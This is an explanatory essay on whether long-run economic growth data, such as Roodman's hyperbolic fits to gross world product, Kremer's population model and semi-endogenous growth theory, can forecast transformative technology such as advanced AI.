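# Economic growth as a guide to long-run technological change

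## What do growth models measure, and what could they predict?

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. Economists have good estimates of it for rich countries over the last century or two, and rough guesses for the whole world over the last ten thousand years. Some people use this record to forecast the long-term future. They fit a curve to it and extend it forward, or they pick a growth rate that would mark a technological upheaval and ask when the world will reach it. Their precedents for such an upheaval are the agricultural revolution, when people took up farming, and the industrial revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. The future upheaval they most often have in mind is advanced artificial intelligence.

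The phrase "growth model" can refer to either a statistical model or a theoretical one. A statistical model is a curve, with some randomness around it, that researchers fit to past data. A theoretical model is a set of equations for how workers, machines and ideas produce output, and how some of that output goes back into producing more of each. Researchers often use a theoretical model to choose which curve to fit.

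### Output, prices and doubling times

Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value added in producing goods and services in a country each year. A baker's value added, for example, is the price of the bread minus the price of the flour, which avoids counting the flour twice. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. GDP divided by population is output per person, which economists also call income per person because what one person pays for goods, another person earns.

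Statisticians measure real growth by removing the effect of price changes. If a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 103 loaves at $2.20 the next, its revenue rises by 13% and its real output by 3%. With millions of goods, they also need a rule for weighting one against another. The usual rule, chain-weighting, weights each good by its current share of spending.

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.02 years, or 35 years. If growth is exponential, the rate stays at 2% and every doubling takes 35 years, however large the economy gets. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares two imaginary economies that start at the same size and both take a century to double for the first time.

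| Size | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate then | Superexponential: year reached | Superexponential: growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.7% | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 300 | 0.7% | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 400 | 0.7% | 188 | 8% |
| 32 | 500 | 0.7% | 194 | 16% |

For the first hundred years an observer would have trouble telling the two economies apart, but by year 194 the superexponential one is about eight times the size of the other. Its growth is also hyperbolic: the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the model output becomes infinite in year 200. The economist Robert Solow once joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually, and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Not all superexponential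 growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. If the growth rate rose by only a tenth of a percentage point each century, output would remain finite in every year.

### Why ideas are different from machines

The usual explanation for why a bigger economy would grow faster starts from a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains the version developed by Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. It can be written as Y = F(A, X), where Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, and X is everything else: labour, equipment, land, raw materials.

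Suppose a laboratory makes an antibiotic and its owners want twice as many doses. They can build an identical laboratory next door, with identical chemists and ingredients. Doubling these inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The owners don't have to invent the antibiotic again, because both laboratories can follow the same instructions, and so could a hundred more. Ideas are "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Inputs such as machines and a surgeon's time are rival. If the owners double the rival inputs and the stock of useful knowledge also grows, output more than doubles. Production therefore has increasing returns to scale once ideas count among the inputs.

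One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per person.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a worked example to show how this produces acceleration. David Roodman wrote the essay at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. His example economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to raise every input to two units. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by four units, from two to six. Because every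 input has tripled, output grows ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the previous generation.

If technology stays fixed at one unit, the same arithmetic gives 1, 2, 4, 8. This is exponential growth, but nobody gets richer, because the number of workers also doubles each time. The acceleration comes entirely from new technology, and it depends on the generous assumption that four times the spending on technology buys four times as much new technology. If ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, growth will accelerate less, and may not accelerate at all.

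### The record in outline

The long world series that recurs in these debates comes from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his essay. A few of its entries appear below, in 1990 dollars, with the average growth rates and doubling times they imply.

| Year | People (millions) | Income per person | GWP ($ billion) | Growth a year since previous row | Doubling time at that rate |
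|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | 1.6 | | |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | 78.4 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | 274 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | 741 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | 5,318 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | 73,640 | 3.9% | 18 years |

The rise from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion is a factor of about 46,000. Until 1820, nearly all of the growth came from population. There were 260 times as many people in 1820 as in 10,000 BCE, while average income had less than doubled.

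The early figures are very uncertain. The first row multiplies a population estimate by an assumed income of $400 per person, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. Roodman uses population figures from the demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." His error margins, taken from a historical land-use database, range from 1% either way in 2000 to 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE. For most dates before 1500 he had no income estimates, so he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption produces at least one known oddity. Historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, yet in the series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

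Figures for single rich countries are more reliable, and they look quite different. US income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling every 41 years. Roodman took those numbers from Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018), *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, which revises the economist Angus Maddison's historical statistics. Maddison had projected past incomes from a single modern comparison between countries, and critics had found that comparisons made at other dates often gave markedly different levels. Since 1870, the average has been nearer 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a chart of that period on which a straight 2% line fits well except during the Great Depression and the wartime recovery.

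World economic growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, which suggests that it could speed up further. But income per person in one of the leading countries has grown at a nearly constant pace for two hundred years, which suggests that growth could stay steady.

### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to make a forecast. The inside view rests on the specifics of the case, as when a family planning a new kitchen adds up the builder's schedule week by week. The outside view rests on base rates, meaning how often or how fast similar things have happened before, as when the family checks how long the last twenty kitchens took. People who rely on the inside view alone tend to be too hopeful, and Kahneman and Tversky found that adding the outside view made forecasts more accurate.

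Roodman applies the distinction to the world economy. His inside view points to world growth of 2.5% a year or less this century. Even on the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in the richest countries grows at a little under 2% a year. Poorer countries grow faster for a while but slow down as they catch up, as Japan did. His outside view is based only on the long series, in which growth has accelerated markedly at least twice. He does not claim that the outside view should take precedence, but he thinks the conflict between the two is informative.

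The line between them is less clear than the kitchen example suggests. Two centuries of steady American growth are also a base rate, taken from a shorter and better-measured period of history. Someone who expects 2% growth next year because growth has been 2% since 1870 is taking an outside view and reaching the cautious conclusion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which period of history is relevant. The historical evidence is also limited where it matters most, because there have been only two great economic revolutions, and the agricultural one mostly happened before anyone kept records.

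### Transformative technology, and two kinds of jump

These forecasts are meant to predict transformative technology, which is technology whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, popularized the comparison by using it to define transformative AI. It sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser (2019), *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller.

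The standard of change "comparable" to industrialisation is also vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one can list impressive advances, such as AI systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs, without knowing what would make the resulting change comparable. Defining transformation as GWP growth above some threshold would make the standard measurable. But growth would then accompany every transformation by definition, and a technology that radically changed warfare or politics without raising output would not count.

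The idea of an abrupt change is also ambiguous. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of 38 technological trends by the research group AI Impacts, last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by the number of years of ordinary progress that arrive at once. If a quantity stands at 600, normally gains two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years' progress in five, which puts it 95 years ahead of schedule. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. In 1945 nuclear weapons raised that to around 4,500 times, a jump of about seven thousand years of progress.

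This is a jump in level. A jump in growth rate is different, and may not be visible when it happens. The important change after the printing press arrived was in the growth rate of Western European book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. The number of books printed in the first few decades was not far out of line with the past.

Over a century, a permanent rise in an economy's growth rate can matter far more than a one-time gain in output. At 2% a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century. With a one-time gain of 50% and the same 2% growth, it grows about elevenfold. If the growth rate instead rises permanently to 4%, output grows about fiftyfold.

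Jumps in the level of progress and jumps in its rate often occur together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change of rate coincided with a jump in level. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and her group had picked the trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. A burst of progress also doesn't have to last. Five record-breaking Egyptian pyramids raised the height of the world's tallest structure to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

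### Four things a guide might foretell

A guide to technological change could predict whether a transition will come, when it will come, how large it will be, and what kind it will be. These four are the criteria for every question that follows, because a method may do well on one and be no help with the others.

Sometimes a trend supplies all four. Until 1957 the fastest way to deliver a bomb across an ocean was by aeroplane. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it sets off at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aeroplane of the day. Rocket speeds were climbing faster than aeroplane speeds. Grace argues that someone who watched both trends could plausibly have forecast a leap in delivery speed when rockets gained the range. That person would have known roughly when to expect the leap, how big it had to be, and that it would involve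 rockets.

GWP is a much less precise guide. If growth has a lasting tendency to speed up, that is some reason to expect another acceleration, but not at any particular time. Predicting a date requires a curve with an exact shape, and the date is sensitive to small changes in the curve's inputs. In the imaginary superexponential economy above, an initial growth rate of 0.5% puts the explosion in year 200. A rate of 0.4% moves it to year 250, and no historian could detect the difference between those rates in ancient data.

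The size of a transition is the growth rate after it, or the ratio of that rate to the one before. In the long series, for instance, growth between 1820 and 1950 was about five times as fast as in the previous three centuries.

Gross world product (GWP) doesn't show which kind of technology produced the growth, because a total in dollars is the same whether the dollars come from steam engines or software. Roodman names AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion, but he bases this on what he knows about computers, not on the GWP series.

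## Has growth fed on itself over the long run?

Some economists think growth was hyperbolic for most of human history because a larger population produced more new ideas, which allowed the population to grow further.

### The hyperbolic equation

Let y be the size of the economy, or of the population. In the hyperbolic model, y changes over time according to

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left-hand side is the amount that y gains in a year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace, and B, the scale effect, determines how strongly size affects the growth rate. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles.

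To solve the equation, put everything involving y on one side, which gives y^(−1−B) dy = s dt. Integrating from the starting size y₀ at time 0 gives

y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = s·B·t

As y grows, y^(−B) shrinks towards zero. It reaches zero, and y becomes infinite, when s·B·t equals y₀^(−B). The growth rate at the start, g, is s·y₀^B, so the waiting time simplifies to

years until infinity = 1 / (B × g)

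In the previous section's imaginary superexponential economy, B was 1 and growth began at 0.5% a year, so the wait was 1/(1 × 0.005), or 200 years.

The formula works from any starting date, so it gives the growth rate at each point. With B at 0.55, the economy grows by 3% a year with 61 years left, by 9% with 20 years left, and by 30% with six years left. Output rises about 66-fold in the first 55 of those 61 years, and the rest of the rise, however large, comes in the last six.

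### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) derives the hyperbolic equation from two assumptions about life before modern times. The first is that every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. A population of 200 million then makes twice as many inventions as one of 100 million, and because ideas are nonrival, all 200 million can use every invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when people have more than they need to get by, and crowding on a fixed amount of land then brings income back down to its old level.

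Suppose a better plough raises harvests by 1%. Families are slightly better off, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. By Kremer's rough figures, the population is then about 3% larger. It also has about 3% more potential inventors, so the next improvement comes sooner.

The 3% comes from the production function. With land fixed, output is A·p^α, where A is technology and p is population, so income per person is A·p^(α−1). For income to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. The quantity 1−α is the share of output that goes to land. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of it, because landlords who take their rent as part of the harvest usually get less than half. If technology grows at a rate of r·p, where r is research productivity per person, then

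population growth rate = r·p / (1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

The prediction applies to the world as a whole, or to any region without outside contact. Belgium was richer than Zaire in 1993 despite having fewer people, because Belgians could use ideas from everywhere and had the education and institutions to do so.

Population growth can still be hyperbolic if ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances. B then falls from 1 to about two-thirds. Growth accelerates more gently, but population in the equation still reaches infinity in a finite time.

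Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Population growth rose from about 0.0003% a year in the earliest period to 2% in the 1960s. He estimates B at 1.03 when he includes the 1970s and 1980s, and at 1.22 when he leaves them out because the slowdown in those decades may reflect a change in how many children people want. The standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, are 0.08 and 0.11. Both estimates give more weight to long periods, in which wars and plagues average out. Weighting every period equally changes the first estimate to 1.43 and the second to 0.91, which are larger shifts than the standard errors suggest. Kremer advises taking all of these figures with a grain of salt.

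A close fit doesn't show that larger populations caused the acceleration. Technology may speed up by itself, because each idea makes later ones easier, and population may simply follow. Kremer calculates that for this explanation to match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth should have become eight times as fast, but no such increase occurred.

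He also compared five regions that lost contact with one another around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the seas: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people means more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 CE, the regions' levels of technology did follow the order of their land area, with the Old World first. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If size were irrelevant, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

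This is good evidence for some effect of scale, but it doesn't show that the number of inventors was the cause, because a continent also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate than an island does. The quantities also fit less well than the order. When Kremer sets his simple model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it gives the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, but his data give 0.36.

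Kremer's fuller model also explains how the process ends. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person rises. Above some level of income, people start having fewer children. Without that change, Kremer notes, the model would make the population infinite at a finite date. Families have in fact become smaller. Roodman puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020 the rate had halved. More output no longer reliably leads to more people, so if growth still feeds on itself, it must do so in another way, such as through spending on research and equipment.

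### Fitting the equation to world output

Roodman looks for the same pattern in GWP, which he thinks is a better indicator than population of the capacity to innovate. He wrote his study in 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026, with data that run to 2019. He extends the hyperbolic equation in two ways:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The δ term represents steady losses, such as when buildings decay or people forget skills. The last term adds randomness, where dW is a tiny random step, up or down, at every instant, and σ sets the typical size of the steps.

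Randomness matters more in a hyperbolic model than in an exponential one. If a plague halves an economy that grows exponentially, the economy stays half as large as it would otherwise have been. In a hyperbolic economy the plague also lowers the growth rate, so the damage compounds. Early good luck compounds in the same way. In one of Roodman's simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. Kremer's method adds a separate random error to the average growth rate of each period, which ignores how a shock early in a period affects the rest of it. This is a problem when the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

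Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories he generated with a known B of 0.552. His method was typically off by 0.05 and the older one by 0.14. The test favors his method because the artificial histories came from his own equation, but it shows how imprecise the older estimates could be. His method gives a B for population that is only about half Kremer's value.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the world economy of 2019, GWP reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but in the model the chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69. This holds only if the equation still applies, and the chance that it doesn't is realistically dozens of orders of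 magnitude larger.

He tried four versions of the data. Two start in one million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE, well after the development of language, which he thinks changed how ideas spread. For the years after 1950, he used either every annual figure or roughly one per decade. Annual figures contain short booms and slumps, and a slump after a boom looks like slower growth at a larger size, which can bias B downwards.

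| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year | Growth in 2019 implied by the fit | Explosion year if growth in 2019 was 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 7.1% | 2080 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 4.4% | 2097 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 8.5% | 2072 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 4.9% | 2083 |

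The median year ranges from 2041 to 2073. It depends more on how the last seventy years are handled than on whether the previous million are included, and large errors in the ancient figures would move the preferred date by only a few years. The modern data even affect what the model implies about prehistory. With annual figures after 1950, the estimated chance that the economy of one million BCE would never take off is 98%, which would make civilisation a fluke. With figures by decade, the estimate is 61%, but its standard error is so large that the true chance could be almost anything.

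In all four versions, exponential growth fits far worse than hyperbolic growth. But a single exponential curve over twelve thousand years is a weak alternative. A sequence of exponential eras, each with faster growth than the one before, would be a stronger alternative.

### Why 2047 and not 2080?

World output was growing by about 3% a year in 2019. With B at 0.55, the simple formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or 61 years, which puts the explosion in about 2080. The fitted model uses the same B and gives 2047.

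The difference comes from the growth rate. In the model, growth depends only on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has grown recently. GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion. Raising 73,640 to the power 0.552 gives 486, and multiplying that by Roodman's estimate of s, 0.000147, gives growth of 7.1% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a wait of 25 years, to 2044. The randomness in the model accounts for the other three years.

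The fitted growth rate is so high because the equation extends a pattern that stopped some time ago. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s. Between 1970 and 2019 it rose more than fivefold. If B was 0.55, that rise should have made growth about two and a half times as fast, but growth slowed to about 3% a year.

The 2080 forecast starts from the observed growth rate, but it also assumes that growth begins to accelerate at once, as strongly as it did on average over twelve thousand years, after half a century of slowing down. Each year that growth stays at 3% before accelerating delays the date by a year, so forty more years of steady growth would move it to about 2120. We can use the formula to estimate how long an explosion would take once hyperbolic growth resumes, but not when, or whether, it will resume.

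### What an infinity can mean

Most people who work with these models expect the equation to stop being accurate before its explosion date, and hardly any think that output will become infinite. There are several ideas about what would happen then.

The simplest possibility is that growth runs into a limit that was too far away to notice before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which discusses AI systems that help to build better AI systems, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that exponential curves usually run into limits too. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and the exponential is still a good description of the early stages. A hyperbola can likewise fit well until growth nears a limit. Because it is so steep near the end, it can cover an enormous range of sizes even if it fits for only a short time. On this view, something that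 the equation leaves out has to take over by 2047, but we can't tell from the date what it will be or how large the economy will be when it does.

Delays could also keep output from reaching infinity, even without a limit on its size. In the previous section's worked example of reinvestment, output rose from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations, and would then rise to 1,764 and about 3.3 million in the next two. This growth is superexponential, but output is still finite at any date because each generation takes the same amount of time. Ord proves more generally that, however much each round of improvement adds, a quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. That can't happen if every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second. In the real economy, a round includes inventing something, building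 it and persuading people to use it. In Kremer's version, it includes raising children.

When growth depends on a power of size, as in the hyperbolic equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that under other equations growth can keep accelerating forever while y stays finite at every date, for example if dy/dt equals y multiplied by its own logarithm. Historical data could hardly distinguish such a curve from a hyperbola with a small B. Delays therefore remove the infinity but leave a huge acceleration possible. Roodman draws the same conclusion about GWP, which he says could still get "stupendously big."

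Another idea, from physics, is that an infinity in the equations marks a change of regime. Liquid water and steam follow different rules, for example, and certain quantities in the equations rise sharply near the boundary between them. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, apply this idea to history by fitting accelerating curves to two thousand years of world population and GDP and to two centuries of stock prices. They conclude that all of them point to a critical time around 2052, give or take ten years. Because real systems have friction and finite size, Johansen and Sornette expect a rounded bend instead of a spike, and they suggest that it began around 1970, when population growth peaked.

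The agreement among the series is less impressive than it sounds. When Johansen and Sornette fitted a simple curve without fixing the critical date in advance, they got 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American stock indices. The dates in the 2050s came from more elaborate curves, with oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. Curves with that many adjustable parameters can fit a short, noisy series in many ways. The idea of a rounded bend also makes the theory hard to test, because faster growth would count as a sign that the critical time is approaching and slower growth as a sign that it has begun to arrive.

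Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability. He starts from the standard growth model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, in which growth settles to a steady rate because the workforce and technology are assumed to grow at steady rates of their own. Roodman removes this assumption and lets output feed back into every input, including people and technology. Steady growth then almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays.

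In one of Roodman's simulations, a small change in the starting values determines whether growth ever takes off. The simulation begins with a population of 1 and with technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 each. The economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800, a date Roodman arranged by choosing the starting values. If technology, capital and skills start at 0.03107 instead, a third of one percent lower, the economy never escapes poverty. The result supports his claim that steady growth needs a special explanation. But it depends on letting output determine population, and that connection weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

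Roodman then adds natural resources to the version of his model that explodes. They renew by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up in proportion to output. For most of the simulation the economy is too small to use much of them, so resources accumulate, and the extra supply brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output takes off, production consumes resources far faster than they can recover, so the stock plunges and output falls to zero.

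People in this simulation don't conserve resources as they become scarce, switch to other sources of energy or clean up the damage they cause, and the production function makes output impossible without natural resources. Roodman hopes these assumptions make the scenario unrealistic, and it isn't evidence that a collapse is likely. It does show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without going to infinity. Until shortly before the collapse, output accelerates much as it would before a lasting boom, so someone who watched only the growth rate couldn't tell which was coming.

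## Does it matter whether one counts people, researchers, output or income?

When Roodman fits the hyperbolic equation to gross world product, the median explosion date is 2047. Fitting it to world population over the same twelve thousand years moves the date to 2175. He also tried average income per person for the world and for France, which he chose because it has long records and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

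| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | Growth in 2019 implied by the fit | Actual growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| French income per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 | 3.1% | 1.2% |

GWP and population have almost the same B because income per person hardly changed for most of the period. GWP was then roughly population multiplied by a constant, so an equation that fits one also fits the other. The dates differ because output has grown much faster than population since 1820. By the formula 1/(B × g), the wait is nearly 150 years at the population fit's growth rate of 1.2% and 25 years at the GWP fit's 7.1%.

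The two income fits are poor. If the simulations start from the income of 10,000 BCE instead of 2019, the median path reaches infinity by about 6800 BCE for the world and 6700 BCE for France. In the data, world income rose only from $400 to $467 between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, or about 0.0015% a year, and then grew rapidly after 1820. A single curve of this kind cannot easily match both the long stagnation and the sudden rise. At an income of $400, the fitted equation gives growth of nearly 0.02% a year, about ten times the rate in the data. With B at 1.70, each small gain in income then raises the growth rate sharply, so simulated world income reaches infinity within about 3,200 years.

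The early income figures are also mostly assumptions. For France, Roodman copied the world figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and the French series has only 21 observations. Hyperbolic growth fits all four series better than exponential growth does, but the evidence is much weaker for France.

Roodman also has a theoretical reason to prefer GWP to income per person. People can reinvest output in machines, schools and laboratories, but they can't reinvest income per person because it is a ratio of output to population.

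### When output stopped turning into people

Gross world product (GWP) doubled nearly nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and population growth accounts for eight of those doublings. GWP has doubled between six and seven times since then, and population growth accounts for fewer than three of them. The rest came from higher income per person.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), dates the break in the leading economies to about 1880. Before then, more output meant more food, so more children survived. Afterwards, people in rich countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Demographers call the move from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

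US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman halved from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth kept speeding up until 1968, long after the change began in Europe, because death rates in poorer countries fell before birth rates did.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the hyperbolic equation to two thousand years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The demographic transition has since slowed population growth and made this famous forecast wrong. Roodman's population curve, fitted to data that include the slowdown since 1968, reaches infinity a century and a half later.

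Even 2175 looks unrealistic, because the curve requires population growth to speed up again. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at about 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, as summarized in the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, population peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

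World population may peak much sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They think world fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman. In 37 countries with recent data, births were 9.3% lower than the UN had projected.

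Economists disagree about why fertility fell. One explanation, which Roodman builds into his theoretical model, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the standard explanations, including women's education, income and housing costs, fits the whole pattern. It is hard to rule out a recovery without knowing why birth rates fell, but there is little sign of one so far.

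The important change for growth models is that population stopped being an accumulable input, one that people can increase by reinvesting output. Machines are still accumulable, but they can't easily replace population in the feedback loop. In Roodman's model, doubling the machines while everything else stays fixed raises output by only 23%, because each worker can use only so many. Davidson argues that growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900 because more output no longer led to more people to use machines and do research, although it still paid for more machines and research.

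### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

If output no longer determines population, then population growth has to enter the model from outside. This leads to semi-endogenous growth theory. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains its main equation, which says how quickly researchers add to the stock of ideas:

dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries; if it is less than 1, some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel out.

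Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, R^λ / A^(1−φ). If φ is less than 1, the bottom of this fraction grows as ideas accumulate, so growth slows unless the top keeps pace. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate of n. The top then grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. For growth to be steady, these must be equal, so

long-run growth = λn / (1−φ)

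Income per person grows at the same rate as ideas if a 1% gain in ideas raises income by 1%. Suppose λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Long-run growth is then 1% divided by 3, or 0.33% a year, and income takes about two centuries to double. If the number of researchers stops growing, long-run growth is zero. People would still make discoveries, but each one would add a smaller percentage to the existing stock of ideas.

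US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, far more than 0.33%. Jones explains the difference with a rough breakdown:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| Better use of workers and other resources | 0.3 | Use can't be better than optimal |
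| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None, if population keeps growing |

On this account, more than 80% of recent growth came from changes that must eventually end. Some may be ending already. Average schooling rose by nearly a year per decade during the twentieth century, but US graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s.

Jones calls these back-of-the-envelope figures, and some are quite uncertain. The 0.3 points for better use of resources are based on a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, whose talents employers had wasted. The split between population growth and a larger research share depends on the assumption that λ/(1−φ) is a third. If it were higher, population growth would account for more of the growth, and the long-run growth rate would be higher.

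Like Kremer's model, this one applies to the whole world, or at least to all the countries that share research, rather than to a single country.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) provides the best-known evidence that φ is below 1. It compares research effort with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. To measure effort, it divides US spending on research and on other intellectual property, such as software and films, by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired.

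This effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by about 4.3% a year. If φ and λ were both 1, productivity growth would also have risen 23-fold. It fell by a factor of slightly less than two, so growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 41.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in narrower fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they studied. Without these cases, one could argue that each field was as productive as ever and that researchers were spread over more fields.

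Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so raising a crop yield from 100 to 101 counts the same as raising it from 200 to 202. Researchers could add the same number of bushels every year and still appear to become less productive. Bloom and colleagues note that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But for the US economy as a whole, Jones puts φ at about −2, which means that even improvements of a fixed absolute size have become harder to achieve.

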